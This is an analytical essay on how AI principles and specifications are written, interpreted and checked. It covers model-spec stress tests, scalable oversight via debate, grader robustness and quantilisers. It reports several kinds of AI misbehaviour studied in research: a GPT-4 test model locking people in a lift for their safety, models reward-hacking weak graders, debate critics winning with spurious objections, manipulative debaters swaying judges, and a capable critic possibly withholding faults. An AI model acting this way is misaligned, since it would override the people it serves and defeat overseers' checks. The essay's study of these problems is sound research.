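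Some of Anthropic's early principles left more to judgement than others. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that favours the response "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". The principle doesn't define "ethical", so the model has to interpret the word. Other early principles were closer to rules, such as one against toxic, racist or sexist responses. Anthropic published a new constitution in 2026.

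People who write principles for AI face a choice similar to that of lawmakers, between precise rules and broad standards. Precise rules are easier to apply but hard to adapt, while broad standards can cover unforeseen situations but leave more to the judgment of whoever interprets them. He et al. point out that legal systems can use broad standards because appeals and precedents constrain how they are interpreted, and that AI training has nothing comparable.

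In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the principles enter training at two stages:

1. A model answers harmful requests. A copy of it criticises each answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, each with a new principle, the developers train a new model on the revised answers.
2. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model decides which answer in each pair fits a random principle better. The developers use these decisions as the signal for reinforcement learning.

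The judge's reading of a principle therefore becomes part of the training, even if nobody notices that other readings are possible. Another method breaks the document into yes-or-no statements about an answer and turns the results into a reward, much like a rubric. Developers also use deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about the written rules before it answers.

### Three hundred thousand dilemmas

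Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) set values against each other in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* to look for cases that written principles leave unsettled. They started from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that other researchers had found Claude models expressing in real conversations. Language models turned 150,000 random pairs of these values into requests in which the two conflict, then wrote versions in which the user openly favours one. In one request, the user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by half, with no caveats.

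Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and each real answer received the score of the description it matched best. Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the request's two values divided them more. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of them.

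To connect this disagreement in model behaviour to a written text, Zhang and colleagues checked whether five OpenAI models' answers complied with the Model Spec of April 2025. Three other models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given the full document and assessed each answer by majority vote. Answers they rated ambiguous counted as failures.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
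|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all fail, the document is probably flawed, because at least one of them should satisfy a consistent document. They grouped the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed by how strongly the models disagreed. All five answers failed on 9.7 per cent of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7 per cent of those with the least.

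The table supports this argument less than it appears to. Among the random requests on which at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6 per cent of cases (1.1/23.9). Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models, the equivalent figure was 6.2 per cent (5.1/82.1). Most of the rise in shared failures therefore comes from a general rise in failures. Disagreement is a good guide to which requests deserve a closer look, but someone still has to find out whether the text or the model went wrong. The researchers give examples of this but no count.

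Some of the examples are clearly faults in the text. The assistant should assume that users have good intentions under one principle and avoid causing harm under others. If a request could serve either research or an attack, refusing it breaks the first principle and answering it breaks the others. In another example, five refusals to explain how to build a gun from household items all passed, although only some of them suggested other ways to stay safe. The document had no rule to separate the more useful refusals from the less useful ones.

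A third example looks more like a case of models not following a clear rule. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The Model Spec required them to present views from any part of the spectrum, and it included an example of the assistant writing a tobacco company's business plan without moral comment. The researchers see a tension with the document's accuracy requirement, but the tobacco example suggests that the Spec's writers had already decided how to treat roughly this kind of request.

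The judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on between 68 and 77 per cent of 5,000 answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three judges together scored 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model provided one. o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. The Model Spec had not made clear whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, all five models fail on 49.4 per cent of the most divisive requests, up from 9.7 per cent.

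The researchers also used the answers to compare the models' values, and reported, for example, that Claude models favour ethical responsibility and OpenAI's models favour efficiency. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about such comparisons in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models to choose between values and allowed them to answer "depends" or "equal preference". Between 48 and 100 per cent of each model's answers to abstract comparisons were neutral, so a test that forces a choice can make a model seem to have firm priorities when it doesn't. The problem is milder in the earlier study because the models could answer freely, but every request was still designed to force a trade-off.

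Mahajan and colleagues also tested the second kind of failure, in which a model doesn't follow a clear text. They gave each model its own ranking of 16 values as an instruction and then presented it with dilemmas. The instruction rarely brought a model's choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it.

### Searching the text for contradictions

Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of a faulty document. Models may differ because of their training, and a contradiction goes unnoticed if they all resolve it the same way. Outsiders also don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train each model. The researchers therefore searched the text itself with a three-step tool called VeriSpec.

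1. It splits the document into rules and records each rule's level of authority, when it applies and what it requires. The August 2026 version gave 405 rules. OpenAI had marked 279 of them, and the researchers used an AI coding tool to mark the rest.
2. It sorts the rules into 32 groups by topic and authority, because checking all of the more than 80,000 possible pairs would cost too much.
3. Claude Opus 5 examines each group five times. To report an inconsistency, it must describe a situation in which two rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why the document's exceptions and examples don't resolve the conflict.

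The tool reported 13 inconsistencies, of which two human reviewers confirmed five (38.5 per cent). The other eight were false alarms. Simpler methods did much worse. When Claude Opus 5 received the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16 inconsistencies, none of them real, often because it had overlooked a nearby exception. When it examined the same 32 groups without having to describe a situation and argue the case, it reported 221 inconsistencies, of which three were real. Requiring a concrete case helped, as it had for RubricArmor's attacker.

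In one of the confirmed cases, a developer wants a program to receive a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and nothing else. Under one rule, the assistant should translate without comment, but under another, it should point out false premises. In another case, a user asks the assistant to add comments to some code and return only the code, which contains a syntax error. The assistant can either fix the error, which the user didn't ask it to do, or return code that won't run. Each rule is clear by itself, but it is unsettled which should give way. The search didn't test OpenAI's models, which may handle all these cases sensibly.

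One of the five confirmed cases is doubtful. A user describes putting their child at risk, then writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows the assistant to be polite to avoid making worries about self-image worse, and another forbids flattery. Because the first rule only permits politeness, an assistant that declines to reassure the user breaks neither rule. The researchers define an inconsistency as a case where no response can satisfy both rules, so this isn't one. Without it, the share of correct reports falls to 4 in 13, or 31 per cent.

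Nobody knows how many contradictions the tool missed. It looks for pairs of conflicting rules, so it isn't designed to find three rules that conflict only when all three apply. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

### Definitions hundreds of lines long

One way to repair an unsettled rule is to decide more cases in writing. Berlin and Swanda did this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) for three categories used in content filters: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Both work at Cisco, which has a commercial interest in such filters. Filters usually define each category in a sentence or two, but Cisco's definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and includes exclusions and worked examples. When models from different companies label a conversation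 differently, an AI system traces the difference to a passage in the definition and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

The researchers tested the finished definitions on ChatGPT conversations that they hadn't used for the revisions. They compared other models' labels with those of Claude Opus 4.6. On whether someone in the conversation intended harassment, the number of disagreements per 1,000 conversations changed as follows:

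| Model | One-paragraph definition | Long definition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

The first row is the study's best result, a 57-fold reduction. Some other reductions were small. For example, Gemini's disagreements about hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7.

The remaining disagreements came from both kinds of failure. In a sample of disagreements among the three strongest models, most were caused by the text. The models cited different genuine passages, such as a rule about slurs or an exemption for education. GPT-5.4 Nano, the weakest model in the table, often failed to follow clear rules. In 93 per cent of its disagreements with Opus, it flagged a conversation that Opus had passed, typically because it reacted to harmful words and ignored the exclusions. People also had trouble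 following the long definitions. On a set of harmful requests, three people who had the full definition of non-violent crime were not unanimous in 301 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 84 for three leading models.

More agreement among readers doesn't mean that the definition of harassment is right. The long version of Cisco's definition excludes abuse aimed at an AI and fiction with no real target, which removes cases that readers used to dispute. A definition under which nothing counts as harassment would produce perfect agreement. Cisco may have good reasons for its exclusions, but the disagreement rates can't show whether it does.

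### Reading rules as a court would

Lawyers also have conventions for interpreting unclear texts, known as canons of construction. A textualist follows the words of a statute closely, while a purposivist looks to its purpose. The choice can matter a great deal when a machine applies the rules. In one test, He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus, GPT-4's response was to lock them in the lift for their safety.

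The researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into plain requirements and asked five models whether the answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. This disagreement is a measure of how unsettled the principles' meaning is, although some of it may come from models misreading a clear rule.

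They measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of readers who judge that an answer complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If nine readers out of twelve accept an answer, it is about 0.81.

One repair leaves the rule as it is and narrows the permitted readings. The researchers wrote twelve reading strategies based on legal canons and told all five models to use the same one. They tried this on the five most disputed rules, and on each rule the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

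In the other repair, one model simulates twelve readers, each with a different strategy, and another model rewrites the rule until the readers mostly agree. A requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a requirement not to "promote or condone" them, and the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

That change helped because an answer can fail to oppose torture without promoting it. A strict reader might fail an answer about boiling an egg under the original rule, but not under the new one. However, the new rule also arguably allows a neutral summary of both sides when someone asks whether slavery was justified, which the original rule excludes. If the developers wanted the model to oppose slavery openly, the revision has created a false inclusion while making its readers more consistent. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change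 in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its writers' intent.

Another rewrite changed "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and the entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The new wording doesn't seem much clearer. Ordinary answers, such as advice about eggs, don't reduce global risks, so the twelve readers may have agreed because they all rejected them. The entropy is 0 whether all the readers accept an answer or all reject it.

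### Clear to a model, unclear to its readers

Instead of looking for disagreement, developers could simply ask a language model whether a rule is clear. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found that this can be badly misleading. Their own measure asks a varied group of readers whether a text permits each of a set of concrete cases, and whether it prohibits it. If x is the group's average answer, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", the disagreement on a case is

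4x(1 − x),

and the text's score is the average over all the cases. The score for a case is 1 when the readers split evenly and 0.36 when nine in ten say that the text permits it. It is also 1 when every reader is undecided. For example, if a school bans AI for homework, readers may not know what the ban implies for a student who uses AI to quiz herself.

The researchers then wrote 20 policies modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. They designed ten to make simulated readers agree and ten to divide them, however clear or vague the wording seemed. For instance, a firm-sounding rule that the people must choose the president may divide readers over whether a vote in parliament is enough. The measure ranked the ten policies meant to produce agreement as the least ambiguous. A language model that rated the texts directly ranked them in nearly the reverse order, even when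 prompted to imagine how people with different views would apply them.

Language models played the readers in this test. The researchers designed it to expose the weakness of direct ratings, in which a model gives its impression of a text, so it doesn't show how often such ratings mislead. In a second test, a group of Americans balanced by political party applied 20 university speech policies to real campus controversies, with 30 people for each policy. The simulated readers' ranking of the policies correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking (1 would be a perfect match), while direct ratings matched the human ranking only weakly. Simulated readers are therefore a rough substitute for people, but a better one than direct ratings.

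Like the entropy of the rewritten rules, this score measures only how readers interpret a text, not whether anyone obeys it or whether it matches what its writers wanted. A university that meant to ban only threats could score near 0 by banning all speech about politics, because readers would agree on what the rule forbids.

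## Debate: using one capable system to expose another's errors

RubricArmor and VeriSpec both rely on a language model to report the faults it finds. A far more capable model with goals of its own might withhold the most useful faults, which is why the sceptic on LessWrong thought people could trust such a critic only if it already shared their goals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two equally capable systems argue before a judge, with each rewarded for exposing the other's errors, so that people don't have to trust either of them.

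Two systems each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than they do, decides which system said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, a system can answer questions without debating. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, honesty is the best strategy, and training can encourage it without anyone having to define it first.

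### A dispute about drinking water

Suppose an AI system proposes that a town save money by taking its water from a nearby river instead of a distant lake, and two debaters argue over whether the plan would harm anyone. Alice says it wouldn't, because the river water meets every legal limit when it leaves the treatment works. Bob says it would, because river water is more corrosive and will dissolve lead from the town's old pipes. Alice replies that the works will add phosphate, which coats the pipes and keeps the lead in. Bob replies that the plan's list of chemicals, on page 212, doesn't include phosphate. The judge checks page 212, finds no phosphate and awards Bob the win.

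The judge didn't need to understand corrosion. Alice could have disputed the chemistry, but she relied on the phosphate, so the judge only had to decide whether the plan included it. A full assessment of the plan might run to thousands of pages, but the debate follows a single line of argument. Bob has every reason to choose the line that is worst for Alice, and a debater who switches lines loses under the rules Irving and colleagues propose.

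### Long questions and short debates

Irving and colleagues make this idea precise by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system supplies an answer with evidence, such a program can settle any question whose evidence is quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns, a suitable judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

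Counting primes shows how debate works. Alice says how many primes there are below 2^100, a 31-digit number, and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, either the counts for the two halves don't add up to it or at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob points to a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. After 100 rounds they have reached a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 100 additions and one test, while counting the primes one by one would take longer than anyone could wait.

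The result assumes that both debaters always find the best move, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the last question. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Debate also doesn't get around the halting problem, since a computer could in principle solve every problem in PSPACE by itself.

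### A flaw that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power hides a serious problem. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano studied debates with people as debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no fix for it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into, say, ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which. If he challenges a true claim,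 Alice wins, and if he happens to challenge the false one, she divides that range into ten smaller ones. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so Bob couldn't find it even by reading her thoughts.

An argument that the water plan is safe could work the same way. It might consist of ten thousand claims about pumps, pipes and chemicals, and Bob might have good reason to think that at least one is false but be unable to say which.

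One remedy is to make the debaters write everything out. In the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters must then produce the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

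### Probabilities in place of accusations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each combination of true and false parts is, instead of having to find the false part. Alice then chooses one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They divide that part the same way, and repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge. At each stage, Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses that amount if she didn't.

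In the example with the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then certain that her argument fails, though he gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a part, says that 90 per cent is too low, and someone checks it. She gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gets

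0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She can't profit unless she knows where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under the protocol, an honest prover who knows the answer to every part and whose argument is stable earns at least a certain positive amount on average, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator can limit her average reward to little more than that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so a prover who is often wrong earns less.

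An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. If two of the eight, chosen at random, are flawed and their findings are reversed, the majority disappears. Each favourable study had a 1/4 chance of being wrong, while the conclusion was certain to fail, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 parts that must all be true, and one part chosen at random is false, each had only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong but the conclusion still fails, so ρ is 100.

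Alice's argument about the ranges has this second form, but so do many honest arguments, including most mathematical proofs. An argument that a plan is harmless can easily have it too, if it depends on each of 100 possible accidents not happening. The protocol can't distinguish honest unstable arguments from dishonest ones, so it rejects both. An honest prover can sometimes avoid rejection by adding overlapping evidence, such as several tests of the same code.

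The theorem has other limits. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each division. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only when the divisions are small. The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, because every step needs the true answers, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find one. The guarantee also concerns the average over many questions, and the judge may still be wrong about any one of them. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. Barnes, replying to a forum post about the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), praised the theory but didn't think it should much change anyone's view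 of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

### Experiments with people and models as judges

The first experiment, in 2018, used handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9 per cent of the time. Many of the liar's wins came from passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules didn't let the honest debater reveal blank parts of the picture.

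Later experiments used questions in ordinary language and compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one system. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments in 2023 and 2024 found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But in some of these experiments the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so part of debate's advantage may have come from quoting it.

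Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed that advantage. Their 507 human judges chose between two statements about a little-known technology, one true and one false, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the technology in general. The votes in the table come from grouping individual judgments afterwards.

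| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant. But a single judge who had read a debate did only a little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The percentages also imply that there were only about 80 people in the consultancy group and 92 in the single-judge debate group, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Language models did worse as judges than the human results would suggest. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

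*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its debates, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairs of models, the judge reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible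 because a critic is unlikely to help a judge that is already as good at spotting errors.

These studies used existing models without further training, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train models by debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them without seeing the right answers. When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. When it trained against a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up for much longer. Training on the right answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between that figure and the 72.6 per cent reached by training alone.

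Debate needed a limit on the critic's length to produce this result. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may also keep out useful detail. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy but made reward hacking worse, with critics winning through spurious objections. The critic can therefore also become an optimiser that finds counterexamples in the judge's weaknesses.

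### What the judge still has to decide

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with a known right answer, so the researchers could score the judges. Questions about harm don't always have one. The debate about the water plan ended with a list of chemicals because everyone already agreed that lead poisoning is a harm.

Suppose instead that Alice and Bob agree on every consequence. The river water will dissolve no more lead than the lake water did, but the town will spend the savings on a swimming pool when it could have replaced the pipes. Bob says the plan harms the children who will go on drinking lead, and Alice says it only fails to help them. Nothing written in the plan settles this. The difficulty is the same as in the example of Batman's golf clubs, and the answer depends on what the judge thinks the children were entitled to expect.

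Debate can still help the judge decide. Bob might show that the council had promised new pipes, or that the judge called a very similar case harmful last week. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes the danger of training an AI on a supervisor's immediate, superficial wishes instead of those she would have on reflection. A good debate gives her more to reflect on, but she still applies her own concept of harm. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit and warned that the complexity result might not carry over if people can't formalise their criteria for judgment.

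Debaters can also exploit a vague concept. Carro and colleagues had to hold each debater to one consistent position, because two truthful models might otherwise use ambiguous wording to defend what was really the same view. In a debate about harm, Alice could use the word narrowly when discussing her own plan and broadly when discussing the alternatives, and Bob would have to notice the shift.

Alice and Bob could also debate a written definition of harm. Bob would look for a counterexample, and Alice would argue that the definition classifies his case correctly. Debate suits this task well because a counterexample is usually short and the judge can often recognise one without a theory of harm, as Plato recognised that the plucked chicken wasn't human. If Bob finds nothing, that is only limited evidence for the definition, as it was with RubricArmor's attacker.

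### Mistaken, persuadable and divided judges

If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018 and suggested taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, or finding out which questions people can't judge reliably. The votes in the experiment by Carro and colleagues support taking a majority vote. The judges' confidence also helped somewhat in identifying questions they couldn't judge reliably. Those who were at least 85 per cent sure after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges, but they made up little more than a quarter of the judges.

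Voting removes mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not those that most judges share. Irving has since noted that even a perfect debate can lead people to a wrong conclusion if they share a bias, because it only gives them the conclusion they would have reached by working through the whole argument themselves. He gives the example of safety research, where people like to believe that a new scheme will work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out a research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute, therefore lists good human input as a requirement separate from debate.

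A debater's style may also sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. When one side argued manipulatively, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The study used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one language model, so unselected attempts might have a smaller effect. But a debater trained over millions of debates might find much more effective styles. The other debater can point out the manipulation, but this helps its case only if the judge then discounts the manipulation.

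Letting judges talk to one another doesn't reliably help. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, discussion left the human judges' accuracy almost unchanged. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Variety among the judges therefore seems to matter more than their number.

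Judges may disagree about the swimming pool without any of them being mistaken, because they may mean different things by "harm". A vote then only selects the more popular meaning. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by admitting ignorance and showing that the ignorance is justified. This rule could be extended to disputes about words, so that a debater could also win by showing that the plan is harmful under one reasonable meaning of "harm" but not under another. The people responsible for the system would then have to choose between the two meanings.

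## Limiting the search, or extending concepts case by case

Debate, rubrics and proofs are all meant to make a definition, or the judge who applies it, hard to fool. Some alignment researchers think this is the wrong aim. If an AI system never searched for mistakes in the definition of its goal, an imperfect definition might do little harm, just as the test "small and black" does no harm to someone who never leaves home.

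### Who is the adversary?

A public chatbot's adversaries are the users who try to make it misbehave. When a system works alone, the adversary that attacks its goal is usually said to be its own planner. Many agent designs contain a model that predicts the result of each plan and a network that rates that result, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest rating. If the network overrates a bad outcome enough, the planner will choose a plan that leads to it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the planner chooses plans only by their ratings.

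Decision theorists call a mild form of this the optimiser's curse. Someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated it, and the overestimate grows with the number of options. Suppose that all plans are equally good and that the errors in their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best-rated of three plans is then overrated by 0.85 points on average, the best of a thousand by 3.2 and the best of a million by 4.9. Because this growth is slow, the argument for robustness also needs the premise that the ratings of a few strange plans are wrong by far more than a bell curve would make likely. The picture of a cat that a classifier labelled guacamole with 99 per cent confidence makes this premise plausible.

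### Two sons

Alex Turner, who helped to develop attainable utility preservation, accepted the premise in 2022 but concluded that people should instead stop designing agents that aim to get a high grade for their plans. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand the system whose plans it grades, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the system. He didn't think simpler goals would help, because a grader for planting flowers or moving a strawberry would have exploitable errors too.

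He illustrated this with a mother who can choose what her son cares about. One version of the boy cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, while the other cares about working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. Then the first boy realises that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher when they keep him near the gym. As he becomes far more intelligent, he finds stranger errors in her ratings. Perhaps she would rate a plan at 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, if it had him draw certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head at an angle of 63 degrees. The second boy has no reason to follow this plan, because it involves no hard work.

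In Turner's account, values are influences on decisions, including decisions about what to think about next. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that looking for things it would mistake for diamonds won't produce many diamonds, so it looks for better ways to make them instead. People behave similarly when they avoid paying someone to write the most persuasive possible case for a bad investment.

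The argument concerns only what the finished agent aims at, and Turner had no objection to grading behaviour during training. He also accepted that the second boy could make bad mistakes by overrating a plan, even though the boy wouldn't be searching for plans to overrate. After reading some popular neuroscience, for example, the boy might ask a friend to operate on his brain to cure his daydreaming.

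### Getting the values right

Somebody still has to give the second boy his values, and they may come out slightly wrong. He might learn to value difficulty, and so enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse marks. Similarly, a trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds might reward an agent for making pictures, and the agent would then pursue pictures with all its ability. According to this objection, Turner compared a flawed grader with correct values, when he should have compared it with values produced by an equally fallible training process.

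Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. For example, a student who cares slightly more about marks and one who cares slightly more about learning can both do well at school. This is a good answer when two agents value the same things in different proportions, but it doesn't help with the agent that wants pictures, because that agent values the wrong thing.

People also disagree about whether an agent would discover "Liemonds", imaginary fakes that its concept of a diamond includes by mistake and that are much easier to make than diamonds. Those who think robustness is necessary expect a clever agent to find Liemonds while looking for ways to make more of what it wants. Those on Turner's side answer that making Liemonds takes different methods, so an agent that studies how to make diamonds has no particular reason to come across them. Both sides could be right about different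 agents. An agent that improves on methods it already knows may never make a Liemond, but one that compares every method it can think of by the number of "diamonds" produced probably will, because Liemonds are diamonds by its own concept.

An agent can also explore the edges of a concept for an honest reason, without trying to fool itself. Suppose a diamond-making system discovers a process that saves a little energy but leaves impurities. Across a large fleet of factories, even a 0.001 per cent saving matters, so the system works out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. It is then looking for whatever takes the least energy to make and still fits its concept of a diamond.

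The 2026 experiments on reward hacking address only part of this dispute. Models trained with a weak grader learned to exploit its mistakes, although nobody had designed them to aim for high marks. Training itself can therefore find a grader's errors, so a grader used in training needs some robustness whatever the finished agent's goals are. But the experiments measured the models' answers, not their aims, so the results don't show whether a trained agent would keep looking for errors.

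If Turner is right, a concept has to hold up when an agent sincerely pursues it, which is easier than holding up when an agent looks for its flaws. This is still demanding, because a sincere agent with new abilities will reach cases that never came up in training. Researchers have proposed keeping the agent near familiar actions, and also teaching it to extend its concepts to unfamiliar cases.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

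Considering only three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because safety also depends on where the plans came from. Jessica Taylor made this idea precise with the quantiliser, a design she developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal.

1. Start with a trusted distribution D, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a careful person would be to take it.
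2. Rank the actions by their score under the imperfect definition of the goal.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

The actions that remain have a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes their new probabilities add up to 1. If Q(a) is the chance that the quantiliser takes action a, then

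Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that the definition fails to count, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the system simply acted like the trusted distribution.

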